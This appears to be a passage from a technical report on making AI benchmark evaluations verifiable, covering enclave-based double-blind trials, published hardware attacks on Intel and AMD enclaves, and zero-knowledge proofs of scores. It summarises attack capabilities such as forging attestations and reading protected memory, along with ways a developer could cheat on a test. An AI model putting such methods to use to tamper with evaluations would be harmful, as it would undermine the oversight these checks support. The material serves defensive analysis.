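The operating system inside the enclave also came from Google. Its source code is open, Google publishes the expected hashes, and outsiders have validated its build process. However, each build needs private signing keys, so outsiders can't reproduce it. Evaluators therefore have to trust Google and the outside validators that the published hashes correspond to the source code.

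Finally, Google's services signed and verified the attestation report. If they had done this for an enclave that didn't exist, AVERI might have encrypted its prompts with a key that Google controlled.

Google was therefore the developer, the cloud host and part of the verification path. It might have been able to read the prompts without help from Intel or NVIDIA, either by hiding code that leaked them in the uninspected part of the software or by falsifying an attestation. Against a deliberate attempt, the prompts' secrecy depended largely on Google's good faith, backed by legal agreements and by the damage to its reputation if anyone found out. Nothing suggests that Google tried, and it had little to gain from a set of prompts for a cheap, year-old model.

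The enclave did more to prevent accidents. In the pilot, the prompts went through a temporary machine designed to keep nothing, so they were unlikely to end up in logs and later in training data. The enclave's memory encryption also made it much harder for a single curious employee with access to the cloud servers to read them. Accidental leaks are probably the more common problem, and the one Trask and colleagues emphasise. Google had no ordinary way to see the prompts, but Isaac and colleagues overstate this when they write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts."

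The 2024 trial divided the roles better, though it had no secrets to protect. Microsoft hosted the enclave, and services run by Microsoft and NVIDIA checked the attestation, so neither Anthropic nor the UK institute controlled the machine or its verification. Trask and colleagues noted at the time that anyone could run such a verification service. An evaluator that doesn't want to depend on the developer could ask for a third company's cloud, an independent verifier and a block on all network access by the model's code.

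Running the enclave on someone else's machines would expose the developer to more risk. In the pilot, Gemini's weights never had to leave Google's own infrastructure, so Google's main concern was the evaluators' code and the replies it released. The pilot therefore provides little evidence about whether a developer would trust an enclave on a stranger's machines. The increase in risk would be smaller for a developer that already rents its computers from a cloud company, because its weights are already on someone else's hardware.

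### Looking inside the model

The trials described so far examined only a model's replies to prompts. Some safety tests also require access to the model's internals, for example to check whether it still has dangerous knowledge that its replies don't reveal. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argued in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* for giving outside evaluators such access securely, and Charnock and colleagues list enclaves among the tools that could make this possible.

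A model's internal signals reveal its weights. Suppose one layer computes y = W · x, where x is a list of 4,096 numbers and W holds the layer's weights. An evaluator who exported x and y for 4,096 suitable tokens, about ten pages of text, could solve for every weight in W, apart from rounding errors. An enclave would therefore not protect the model for long if it let evaluators take out whatever they measured.

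*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a design in which evaluators request measurements through a standard interface and never receive the raw weights. A separate stage controls how much information leaves the enclave. According to the paper, the enclave hardware was ready for use, but the measurement interface still had to be built and tested.

Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, tested part of a similar design in 2026 on a platform from the company Tinfoil. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), published on Tinfoil's website, describes the test. The test used GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, running on eight H200 GPUs. vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK institute, copied the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer.

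The enclave made GLM-5.1 about 33% slower with the tool attached, compared with about 7% in normal use. The extra delay arises because the tool changes how instructions reach the GPU. A GPU needs hundreds of instructions to produce one token, and normally the software records the sequence once and then replays it with a single command. The tool's code doesn't run during a replay, so the tool has to switch replay off, and the main processor then sends each instruction separately. In an enclave, this traffic passes through the encrypted link between the processor and the GPU, where most of the delay arises.

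The tool slows a model down even without an enclave. For another model, it raised the time for the same job from 0.445 to 1.567 seconds, and the enclave raised it to 2.168 seconds. McCann-Sayles and Verma think a redesigned tool could recover some of the lost speed by switching off replay only for the layers under study. The slowdown seems acceptable for occasional audits, though Tinfoil sells the platform and so has an interest in a good result. GLM-5.1's weights are public, so the test didn't involve the harder problem of how many activations an evaluator may safely take away.

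Testing medical AI raises a similar conflict over confidentiality, because hospitals can't simply send patients' scans to the companies whose models they want to test. MedPerf, another MLCommons project, sends the models to the hospitals instead, so the data never leaves the hospital. Trask and colleagues report that MedPerf has also evaluated encrypted medical-imaging models in Confidential Space, the Google Cloud enclave service that hosted the double-blind pilot.

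### Lawyers and code reviewers

Trask and colleagues conclude that computing overhead is no longer the main bottleneck for double-blind evaluations. Legal agreements, code review and coordination took the most effort. They give no hours or costs, so this is the participants' judgement, not a measurement. It fits the 2024 trial, in which human steps took about 27 of the 28 minutes even though the model was public and the test had five rows.

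The conclusion may not hold for every model. The pilot used a small model on one GPU, and Trask and colleagues say their next step is to use clusters of many machines. The 2024 team warned that in a cluster, the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal information about a model's design. The GLM-5.1 test suggests that eight GPUs are enough for a fairly large open model, but some proprietary models are probably too big to run on eight.

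Some of the human work should decrease with practice. Two organisations can reuse a legal agreement for later tests, and a standard interface for language models means the evaluator doesn't have to write new code for each model. Code review is harder to reduce, because a developer may change its inference software after the evaluator has approved it. If every update needs another review by lawyers and engineers, evaluators will probably use enclaves only for a few important tests a year.

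Trask and colleagues want the checks to become as simple as the browser's padlock, with almost no human effort. The padlock works because browser makers decide which certificate authorities to trust and remove those that misbehave. Evaluators would similarly need independent organisations to review the enclave software and publish the hashes they approve. If the developer supplied both the software and the list of approved hashes, the check would provide little more than the developer's own assurance.

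As of early December 2026, no other developer of a leading closed model appears to have announced a double-blind trial. Developers that want to run one can use PySyft, Cove or ManaTEE. TikTok started ManaTEE in 2024, and it now belongs to an industry consortium under the Linux Foundation. ManaTEE's attestations include a hash of the model.

New laws may create more demand. From January 2028, Illinois will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits and publish summaries. According to MINT Research's summary, Carly Tryens of AVERI argues that such rules call for security and privacy in audits but include little guidance on how to achieve them.

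The following table compares the trials that used a named language model:

| Trial and parties | Hardware | Model | Test | Running time or speed | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 trial: OpenMined, Anthropic, UK AI Safety Institute | H100 and AMD processor on Microsoft Azure | GPT-2 | Five rows of CAMEL-bio | 1 min 11 s, in a session of 28 min 3 s | No score |
| Attestable Audits, 2025: University of Cambridge | AWS Nitro Enclaves, 4 processor cores, no GPU | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 4-bit | 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks | 1.84 tokens per second | 51.4% on MMLU; 0.47 for summary similarity; 2.4% toxic replies |
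| White-box test, 2026: Pour Demain, Tinfoil | Eight H200s | GLM-5.1 | Copying out internal activations | About 33% slower than without an enclave | Timings only |
| Double-blind pilot, 2026: Google DeepMind, AVERI, MLCommons, OpenMined | One H100 and Intel processor on Google Cloud | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Unused AILuminate prompts | Not published | No score; confidential report to Google |
| Double-blind pilot, 2026: Google DeepMind, Singapore AI Safety Institute, OpenMined | GPU enclave on Google Cloud | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Private prompts on harmful content in Singapore's context | Not published | No score |

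## What the security of an enclave depends on

An attestation shows the evaluator which software an enclave has loaded. It doesn't show that the chip protects that software as well as its maker promises. When the evaluator sends in its 500 items, their secrecy and the correctness of the score depend on five assumptions:

1. The chip maker keeps its signing keys safe and certifies only genuine chips.
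2. The chip's design and closed firmware have no flaw that an attacker can use.
3. The cloud operator does not collude with the chip maker.
4. Nobody with physical access tampers with the machine.
5. The software that the two parties reviewed has no flaw that lets data out or changes the score.

The signing keys matter because nothing else distinguishes a real attestation from a forged one. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, points out that anyone who holds a chip's key, or who can certify a new one, can produce a valid attestation for any software without having the chip. AMD, Intel and NVIDIA can each do this for their own products. A chip maker acting alone could forge an attestation, but the evaluator's files would still go to the cloud operator's machines. If the chip maker and the cloud operator worked together, they could present a fake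 enclave that passed every check, then receive and decrypt the test items.

Outsiders can't read most of the firmware, so they rely on the maker and a few researchers to find its flaws. According to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk, Google found in February 2025 that AMD's processors used an insecure hash when checking signatures on microcode, the lowest layer of instructions inside the chip. An attacker could have loaded malicious microcode underneath a supposedly protected machine.

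The parties have the most control over the reviewed software. Gloria Z describes commercial designs that reduce the software to little more than the operating system's core, a start-up program and the application, because every extra component might contain a flaw.

### Hardware attacks published in 2025 and 2026

Between September 2025 and November 2026, researchers published at least seven attacks on the enclaves in Intel's and AMD's server processors. Three require installing a small device in the server.

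Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and other universities, worked on servers with the older DDR4 memory. Another attack, TEE.fail, worked on the DDR5 memory in current servers. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that TEE.fail could extract attestation keys. NVIDIA's confidential mode relies on an enclave on the main processor, so the attack also undermined the GPU's attestation.

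The DDRop attack followed in September 2026. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of parts at $159, excluding labour. The attacker needs one short visit to install the device and does the rest through software. On Intel's TDX, the team could read another customer's protected memory in the default mode. They did not show this in a stricter optional mode, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). But even the stricter mode would not stop an attacker from obtaining a valid attestation for a machine running different software.

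The other four attacks affect AMD's SEV-SNP and don't require physical access to the machine. StackWarp let a malicious host run its own code inside a protected machine, according to The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing*, a page of news summaries. Fabricked gave the host full access to protected memory and let it forge attestations, with a 100% success rate according to Tom's Hardware. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes the two most recent attacks. Skyfall exposed data, including a disk-encryption key in a test. Mior let the host forge attestations, and it let the host read and change protected memory in all 1,000 attempts.

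| Attack | Guarantee lost | Products affected | Access and cost | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, September 2025 | Secrecy and integrity of memory | Intel Scalable SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Brief physical access; under €50 | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Secrecy of memory and attestation keys | Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5; NVIDIA's GPU attestation | Physical access; under $1,000 | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
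| StackWarp, January 2026 | Integrity of the running software | AMD EPYC processors | Control of the host's software | Rated low severity; server patches available since July 2025 |
| Fabricked, April 2026 | Secrecy and integrity of memory; attestation | AMD EPYC processors | Control of the host's software | Fixed |
| DDRop, September 2026 | Integrity of memory; on TDX, also secrecy and attestation | Intel TDX, Intel Scalable SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Control of the host's software and one short visit; $159 in parts | Both vendors knew before publication; their earlier statements exclude physical attacks |
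| Skyfall, November 2026 | Secrecy of data in the enclave | AMD EPYC processors | Control of the host's software | Microcode dated 12 August; firmware for server makers planned for November |
| Mior, November 2026 | Secrecy and integrity of memory; attestation | Tested on one AMD Zen 5 chip; Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected | Control of the host's software and start-up firmware, plus a device such as a graphics card | Security firmware dated 12 August; firmware for server makers planned for December |

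Vendors generally patch flaws that can be exploited through software but decline to patch those that require physical access. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation for TEE.fail because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025), and SecurityWeek reported similar responses to Battering RAM. AMD has made at least one exception. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes from December 2025 for a flaw that requires physical access.

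A firmware update probably can't fix the weakness behind DDRop. De Meulemeester and colleagues explain that current chips can confirm that data in memory is encrypted but not that it is up to date, because the designers left out that guarantee so the chips could handle large memories. They also object to how vendors limit the scope of protection, since confidential computing is sold as protection even from the cloud provider, which owns the machines. Ars Technica's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* also criticises exaggerated promises by companies that use enclaves. The vendors' position is reasonable as a statement of what the chips can do, but an evaluator who reads only the marketing could easily miss those limits.

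There is little sign that anyone has used these attacks outside a laboratory. The Hacker News (2025) reported no known use of TEE.fail. This is only mildly reassuring, because KU Leuven says an attacker could carry out Battering RAM without leaving a trace.

Vendors also exclude many side channels, which are indirect signals such as timing or patterns of memory use. *TDXRay* (2026) studies what the host can still observe on Intel's TDX. It says that most deployments leave these signals out of their threat model and that application developers lack practical tools for measuring them. AMD's bulletin on *TDXRay* calls the techniques known and out of scope, and advises developers to write code whose timing doesn't depend on secrets. That is practical for a small encryption routine but much harder for all the code that serves a language model.

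### Who could attack an evaluation, and what they would gain

DDRop requires control of the host's software and a person who can reach the server. Few outsiders have both. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and legal compulsion among the ways to get physical access. A company that runs its own data centre doesn't need any of these, because it can send an employee to the rack. If the company or its subsidiary also developed the model, it has a motive to obtain the test items or a better score.

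Google was in this position in the 2026 pilot, as developer, host and part of the verification path. The pilot ran on Intel's TDX, and DDRop became public 18 days after the announcement. Physical attacks weaken the claim that only collusion between the cloud operator and the chip maker could expose the prompts, because an operator acting alone could now break the enclave for the price of a cheap phone. (Google researchers helped to discover both DDRop and Skyfall, so the company is at least paying to have such holes found.)

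The damage from a successful attack depends on what the attacker takes. Leaked prompts spoil the test, but the evaluator can write another. If a test had 500 items and each took $300 to write and review, replacing it would cost $150,000. An unnoticed leak does more harm, because the evaluator keeps publishing inflated scores. Prompts about weapons or cyberattacks could also be dangerous in themselves.

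Leaked weights are worse for the developer because nobody can take them back. A competitor could run the model without paying for its development, and a criminal could remove its safeguards. Unmitigated Risk's timeline includes a 2024 attack called HyperTheft, which extracted model weights through a side channel.

An attacker may be able to forge a score without access to the machine that was supposed to run the test. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, explains on its blog that a key stolen from one processor compromises only that processor's identity, but a remote verifier can't tell that the key has been stolen. Someone who broke into a single server in a private laboratory could therefore sign results for runs that never happened. If the evaluator grades the replies itself, as AVERI did in the pilot, a false attestation can't change the marks, but it could still hide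 that the replies came from a different model, perhaps a more cautious one than the developer sells.

Forgery can also cause a leak if the evaluator encrypts the test items for a fake enclave. Rerunning the test can correct a forged score if somebody becomes suspicious, but it can't make leaked items or weights secret again.

### Defences and their costs

The most useful precaution is probably a neutral host, meaning a cloud company with no stake in the result. Its technicians could still tamper with the server, but somebody would have to bribe or compel them. The developer bears most of the burden, because its weights leave its own infrastructure and it may have to adapt its software to unfamiliar machines.

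The evaluator also has to make sure that it is connected to the neutral host. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden. The team tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a network connection, and none stopped an attacker from diverting the connection to a compromised machine. An attestation identifies the software but not where it runs. Since each chip has its own certified key, the evaluator could ask the host for a list of its chips beforehand and reject attestations from any others. This would take some administrative work, and a large cloud company may not want to reserve particular machines for one customer.

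Rejecting outdated firmware has almost no downside when current firmware is available. The attestation includes version numbers, and Gloria Z recommends treating older versions as insecure as soon as a fix comes out. AMD's December 2025 bulletin also lists a status bit that verifiers can check for the fixed versions. But fixes can take months to reach the machines. AMD planned to give server makers the platform firmware for Mior only in December 2026, after the attack was public, and customers must then wait for the server maker's own update. A strict evaluator might have no suitable AMD machine for several weeks. The rule also doesn't help against DDRop, which worked on an up-to-date Intel system.

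Running the same test on enclaves from two vendors, such as Intel and AMD, and publishing both attestations makes a score harder to forge, because a cheat has to fake both. The parties pay for twice as much computing and have to review two configurations. Secrecy is weaker, because a break in either enclave exposes the test items and model weights. Both machines would probably use NVIDIA GPUs, so a flaw in those could affect both results. Two vendors therefore make sense for an open-weight model on a test that the evaluator is about to publish, but less so when both sides have valuable secrets.

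Physical inspection addresses tampering directly. Gloria Z notes that cameras and locked cages normally deter a rogue employee. They are less effective when the suspect owns the cameras, so the evaluator would need its own inspector. An attacker can install DDRop's device in minutes, so one visit before the run isn't enough. The inspector would have to seal the server or stay with it until the test ends, and for a benchmark that finishes in an hour, the inspector's travel could cost more than the GPUs.

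Using each test only once makes a leak less valuable. If the evaluator publishes the items after the run, an attacker who reads them a month later gains nothing. The attacker has to succeed before or during the run, although a device installed weeks earlier would already be in place. The evaluator also has to pay for new items each time, which is expensive for tests like First Proof, and retiring the items doesn't protect the model's weights.

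For an ordinary benchmark, a neutral host, a list of accepted chips and a strict firmware rule seem worth the trouble. Inspections and duplicate runs are easier to justify when a lot of money or a legal decision depends on the score.

### Whether enclaves are good enough for high stakes

Gloria Z wrote the June 2026 analysis for a technical governance fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international treaty to restrict dangerous AI development. The analysis examines whether rival countries could use enclaves to check that data centres were following such a treaty. Its views are the author's and not necessarily MIRI's.

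The analysis concludes that today's enclaves fall short. A government could have physical access to its own data centres for months and influence over its chip makers, so it could break several of the five assumptions at once. Gloria Z considers it probably unacceptable for a treaty to rely only on vendors based in one country. Even a perfect enclave would leave a gap, because an attestation covers one protected machine and the host can start another that nobody attests. If a data centre with 10,000 GPUs hid 1% of its capacity, and each GPU performed 10^15 operations a second, the hidden part would perform

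100 × 10^15 = 10^17 operations per second

and would take about 100 days to reach 10^24 operations, which Gloria Z gives as the strict threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty. This gap matters much less for a single benchmark score, where nobody needs to know what the other machines are doing.

Gloria Z still favours enclaves. According to the analysis, most of the security problems are fixable, and commercial demand for private AI services will probably pay for much of the work. The hardest problem is that a few companies create or certify all the keys. One possible remedy is to derive each key from tiny physical irregularities in the chip, which would tie the key to that chip. Another is open hardware. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra publish security chip designs, some of which are already used in commercial products. Publishing a design doesn't prove that a factory followed it, so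 an inspector would still have to check the manufacturing.

Schambach and colleagues are more confident in existing hardware. They say their system is designed to withstand an attacker who controls all the host's software and can physically probe the memory, though they exclude side channels. The published attacks make this claim hard to accept. Schambach and colleagues tested the system on a server with Intel Xeon 6900-series processors, and Intel lists Xeon 6 among the processors that the TEE.fail research covers. Trask and colleagues argue more modestly that enclaves mainly prevent accidental leaks and make deliberate ones harder. That argument still holds fairly well after the attacks of 2025 and 2026, because an accidental leak doesn't involve anyone opening a server.

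Much of the disagreement comes from people assuming different attackers. A developer has little reason to risk a scandal over a few hundred prompts for a public leaderboard, and an enclave on a neutral host is a large improvement on sending the prompts to the developer in plain text. But if a failed test could delay a product worth billions, an attack that takes $159 and one visit to the rack would be easy for the developer to carry out. When the stakes are that high, an enclave on the developer's premises doesn't seem good enough without independent inspection.

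### Models that need many GPUs

Gloria Z notes that leading models are too large for a single enclave, so the protection has to cover several devices. This already works within one server, as the test of GLM-5.1 on eight H200s showed. Physical security inside the server matters more for H100s, though, because their direct links are unencrypted.

Confidential computing is being extended to larger groups of GPUs. Google announced confidential cluster nodes with H100s in May 2025, according to Unmitigated Risk. In January 2026, NVIDIA announced that its Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs, would support confidential computing across the whole rack. A model that spans several servers still needs an attestation from each server and encrypted connections between them. If a developer divides a model's layers evenly among 16 servers, someone who breaks into one server gets about a sixteenth of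 the weights. If that server receives the prompts, the intruder can also read the entire test.

On a single GPU, the slowdown depends heavily on how the evaluator runs the test. Schambach and colleagues measured a throughput overhead of 63% when the GPU handled one request at a time and 35% when it handled 64 together. The added delay before the first token fell from 38.3% for 32-token prompts to 11.2% for 1,024-token prompts. An evaluator can usually send its 500 items in large batches, so the lower figures are more relevant to benchmarks than to live chats.

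Larger models don't necessarily slow down more, since the far bigger GLM-5.1 was only about 7% slower in normal use. One likely reason is that a large model takes longer to calculate each token, so the fixed delays from encryption make up a smaller share of the time. There seem to be no comparable published measurements for models spread over several servers, and the network between the servers could change the result considerably.

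## Zero-knowledge proofs of benchmark scores

A zero-knowledge proof can let people check a score without trusting a chip or cloud operator, but the prover needs much more computing power. One of the fastest systems of 2026 takes about 70 to 95 times as much GPU time to prove that a reply came from a language model as the model takes to generate it.

### The claim to prove

Suppose the developer has committed to the model's weights W, and the evaluator has committed to a test D of n items, each with a question xᵢ and a reference answer yᵢ. If f(W, x) is the model's reply to a question x, the claim is:

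f(W, xᵢ) = yᵢ for at least k of the n items

For a score of 71% on 500 items, n is 500 and k is 355. The public sees n, k and the two commitments. The weights, items, replies and all intermediate values can stay secret, and cryptographers call these secrets the witness.

The proof also has to show that the weights and items match the two commitments. Otherwise the prover could use any weights and any test that gave the right score. The proof therefore has to cover the hashing too. SHA-256 is awkward to prove because it operates on individual bits, so designers often prefer hashes built from additions and multiplications. An evaluator that might want a proof later should choose its hash with this in mind, or publish one commitment with each kind of hash.

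Most systems use a zk-SNARK, short for zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which proves how well a model with secret weights does on public text, uses "succinct" to mean that the proof's size and checking time grow more slowly than the calculation. "Non-interactive" means that the prover writes the proof once and anyone can check it later. In the example with the coloured balls, Ben had to be there to swap them at random. A non-interactive proof instead takes such random choices from a hash of everything the prover has written so far. The security argument for this step usually treats the hash as a random oracle, as Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues explain in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025).

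### Turning a model into arithmetic

The prover first rewrites the model as an arithmetic circuit, a long list of additions and multiplications of whole numbers modulo a large prime. This suits language models fairly well because most of their computation is multiplication and addition.

The trouble is that weights are fractions, such as 0.73, and computers round after almost every step. Arithmetic modulo p has no built-in rounding. The prover therefore quantises the model, turning its numbers into integers with a fixed scale. At a scale of 100, a weight of 0.73 becomes 73 and an input of 1.5 becomes 150. Their product is 10,950, which stands for 1.095 at a scale of 10,000. To return to a scale of 100, the prover supplies a quotient q = 109 and a remainder r = 50, and the circuit checks that

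100 × q + r = 10,950 and 0 ≤ r < 100

If the programmer forgot the condition on r, a dishonest prover could claim that q = 0 and r = 10,950, or choose almost any other q, and so control the output of every layer with a proof that still passes. Somebody therefore has to review the circuit as carefully as they would review the software in an enclave.

Some steps in a neural network are not sums or products. For example, max(0, x) replaces negative numbers with zero. Circuits usually handle these steps with a lookup table. The designers publish a table of all permitted pairs of inputs and outputs, and the prover shows that each pair it used is in the table. *NanoZK* (2026) uses 16-bit tables, which have 65,536 possible inputs, for softmax (the step that turns scores into probabilities) and several similar functions. The tables barely changed how well the model predicted text. However, *OpenLLM*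 (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) names non-linear steps and the conversion of real numbers as major sources of extra work and possible loss of precision.

A proof would be of little use if the reader had to repeat the whole calculation to check it. Rusins Freivalds found a way around this for matrices (rectangular arrays of numbers) in the 1970s. Suppose someone claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has 4,096 rows and columns. Multiplying them again in the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications. The checker can instead pick a random list of numbers v and test whether

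A × (B × v) = C × v

Freivalds' check takes about 50 million multiplications, and a wrong C passes with a probability of at most 1 in p. However, the checker must still see the matrices. Modern proof systems avoid this by encoding the calculation in polynomials, committing to them, and checking them at a few random points. The prover mixes in random numbers so that the values at these points reveal nothing about the secrets.

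### The first general design

In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), Tobin South and colleagues present what they describe as the first end-to-end demonstration of zero-knowledge proofs for evaluating arbitrary machine-learning models. They use software called ezkl to convert a model from a standard file format into a circuit. The weights are secret and the test questions are public. Each proof includes the hash of the weights, H(W), so a reader can check that the same weights produced all the answers.

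They measured the cost of proving one output from each of several small models, including these:

| Model | Parameters | Time to prove | Time to check | Proof size | Proving key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 3,600 | 0.3 s | 0.02 s | 21 KB | 14 MB |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 0.03 s | 15 KB | 390 MB |
| LSTM (an older type of text model) | 29,000 | 35 s | 0.10 s | 41 KB | 4.1 GB |
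| Image generator (decoder only) | 1,065,000 | 142 s | 0.42 s | 1.9 MB | 16 GB |
| nanoGPT (a small transformer) | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 2.69 s | 0.7 MB | 219 GB |

Proving time depends on how many operations the model performs, which is why nanoGPT took far longer than an image generator with four times as many parameters. The proving key, a file that the prover has to hold in memory, was the main limit on model size. South and colleagues made a separate proof for each token, so proving a 200-token reply from nanoGPT would take about 155 hours unless several machines shared the work.

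The developer can use the replies before the proofs are ready. It can run the test at normal speed, save the inputs and outputs, and build the proofs afterwards. This also lets it check how much quantisation has changed the score before building any proofs.

South and colleagues describe three ways to combine the proofs into a score. The developer can simply publish them all in a bundle, and readers can count the correct answers. Readers can then also look for other patterns, such as a face-recognition model that does worse on some groups. But the bundle includes the model's outputs, which a competitor could use to train an imitation. A second circuit can check all the proofs and merge them into one, which costs extra and still reveals the outputs. Or the second circuit can also do the grading and release only the score:

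k = b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ

where bᵢ is 1 if the reply to item i matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. This circuit has to check that every proof contains the same H(W). For a sealed test, it should also check that each committed item appears exactly once, or the prover could leave out the items that the model got wrong.

The same method can hide the questions from the public. South and colleagues point out that a score on a completely unknown test means little on its own, and suggest proving separate facts about the test, tied to the test's hash. Such a proof could show, for example, that no question appears twice, though it could hardly show that the questions are sensible.

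Their system also depends on a set-up procedure that generates secret random numbers. Anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. Many people therefore contribute to the procedure, and it is secure if at least one of them deletes their part. Proof systems built only on hashes don't need this step.

Guo, Guo and colleagues (2025) note in *Architecture-private Zero-knowledge Proof of Neural Networks* that existing proofs for image-recognition networks reveal the number, order and size of the layers, even though they hide the weights. A developer that treats its architecture as a trade secret may object to this more than to the computation required.

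### The prover has to see the test

A developer that proves its own score on a hidden test has to receive the questions, because a zero-knowledge proof hides secrets only from the people who check it. In *NanoZK*, for example, the company running the model sees every prompt in readable form. The public learns nothing about the test, but the developer is the one most likely to train on it.

The evaluator could build the proof instead, but it would need the weights. If the model is open-weight, the evaluator can download it, run the sealed test in private, and publish the score with a proof that those weights and that test produced it. Outsiders can check the score, and no test item leaves the evaluator's computers. For a closed model, the evaluator and the model's owner would have to compute the replies jointly without revealing the test or the weights to each other, which is much slower.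 Rajore and colleagues add that in such a protocol the evaluator should prove in zero knowledge that it has entered the test it committed to. An enclave makes this proof unnecessary because it can open the commitment itself.

If the developer builds the proof, a commit-and-reveal schedule limits the harm. The developer publishes H(W) before receiving the questions, then returns the replies with a proof that the committed weights produced them.

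If the developer trains the model on the questions after their release, the weights no longer match H(W). The developer also can't submit answers written by human experts, because it can't prove that the model produced them. First Proof's first batch didn't rule out either of these between releasing the questions and collecting the answers.

Committing to the weights isn't enough, because a developer could leave them unchanged and put 500 worked solutions into the system prompt, the instructions that a model reads before each question. The commitment should therefore cover the system prompt and every setting that affects the reply. Readers also need to know about any other models the developer committed to, because it could commit to 20 and report only the best.

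The developer doesn't have to see the answer key. It can prove that replies with a certain hash came from the committed model. The evaluator then grades the replies and gives a second proof that replies with that hash match the committed key on at least k items. For multiple-choice questions, the second proof only involves comparing short strings, so it should require little computation.

The developer still has the questions afterwards, so the evaluator can't trust the test for that developer's next model. Proofs by the developer therefore make most sense for a test that the evaluator already planned to retire. With such a proof, the evaluator doesn't have to publish the questions, so the test remains usable for other developers.

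### P4Bench: proving the answer instead of the model

In P4Bench, a benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, developers prove only that they have correct answers to public problems, so the model doesn't have to run inside the proof. Anyone can check the proofs without learning the answers, so submissions don't leak solutions into the next round of training data. *EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles hidden in stories, lists P4Bench as a 2026 ICML workshop paper.

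This requires problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. P4Bench uses two kinds. In satisfiability problems, the solver has to find true-or-false values that satisfy every part of a logical formula, such as

(a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c)

If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the circuit can check this with three equations:

(1 − a)(1 − b) = 0, a(1 − c) = 0, b × c = 0

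The values a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1 satisfy all three. The circuit also has to check that each value is 0 or 1, for instance by requiring that a(1 − a) = 0. A formula with 1,000 parts of three variables each would need a few thousand multiplications. By comparison, nanoGPT uses about 51 million operations to produce a single output.

In discrete logarithm problems, the solver has to find a hidden exponent. For example, the x that gives 3^x = 12 modulo 17 is 13. With such small numbers anyone can try every exponent, but with numbers hundreds of digits long no known method works on an ordinary computer.

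A method that Claus Schnorr published in 1989 shows how someone can prove that they know such an exponent without revealing it. Anna picks a random number, say 7, and sends Ben 3^7 mod 17, which is 11. Ben replies with a random challenge, say 3. Anna multiplies the challenge by her secret exponent and adds her random number, which gives 7 + 3 × 13 = 46. She reduces this modulo 16, because powers of 3 repeat every 16 steps modulo 17, and sends Ben the result, 14. Ben then checks that

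3^14 = 11 × 12^3 (mod 17)

Both sides equal 2. Anna's random number masks the exponent, so Ben doesn't learn it. Someone who didn't know the exponent could pass only by guessing the challenge in advance, which is practically impossible when the numbers are large. In a non-interactive version, a hash supplies the challenge. Including the developer's name in that hash stops a rival from submitting a copy of the proof as its own.

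Zhao and colleagues instead write both kinds of check as zk-SNARK circuits. They report that the benchmark separated leading language models by ability, and that generating and verifying the proofs was practical. The second claim is plausible because the proof covers only the check of the answer, so the computation it needs doesn't depend on the model's size.

But the proof shows only that someone knew an answer, not that the model found it unaided. If a puzzle is small enough for a language model to solve by reasoning, a conventional solver can almost certainly solve it too, probably in seconds. A developer could also use such a solver to produce training data from the published problems. Organisers can easily generate new puzzles so that training on old ones helps less, but only a proof of the model's calculation or a supervised run would show that the model solved them. The approach also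 doesn't work for essays, medical advice or anything else that a short program can't check.

### Randomness, judges and tools

A real benchmark run often involves more than a fixed model and a list of correct answers. The proof has to cover everything that affects the score, or someone has to vouch for the parts it leaves out.

Most chatbots choose each token partly at random. If the developer can choose the random numbers, it can retry every item until the model gets it right. A model with a 30% chance of solving an item on one attempt has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in ten:

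1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 0.97

If a model picks its tokens at random, a developer could rerun it until it succeeds, and a proof of the successful attempt would be valid. The simplest remedy is to require the model to always pick the token with the highest score. Lagrange Labs' *DeepProve*, an open repository of proof software, includes this choice in its proofs. Some models do worse under this rule, so the parties can instead take the random numbers from a public source such as drand, using a value that drand publishes only after the developer has committed to the model. The circuit then checks that each token follows from the model's probabilities and that public value, so each question has only one valid reply.

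If a language model grades the replies, the proof must also cover the judge's calculation. The judge processes the question, the reply and usually a reference answer, so a judge about as large as the tested model can easily double the computation needed for the proof. The proof can leave out an open-weight judge if the replies and the answer key are public, because anyone can rerun it. If the judge is another company's closed model, that company has to build its part of the proof and will see the replies.

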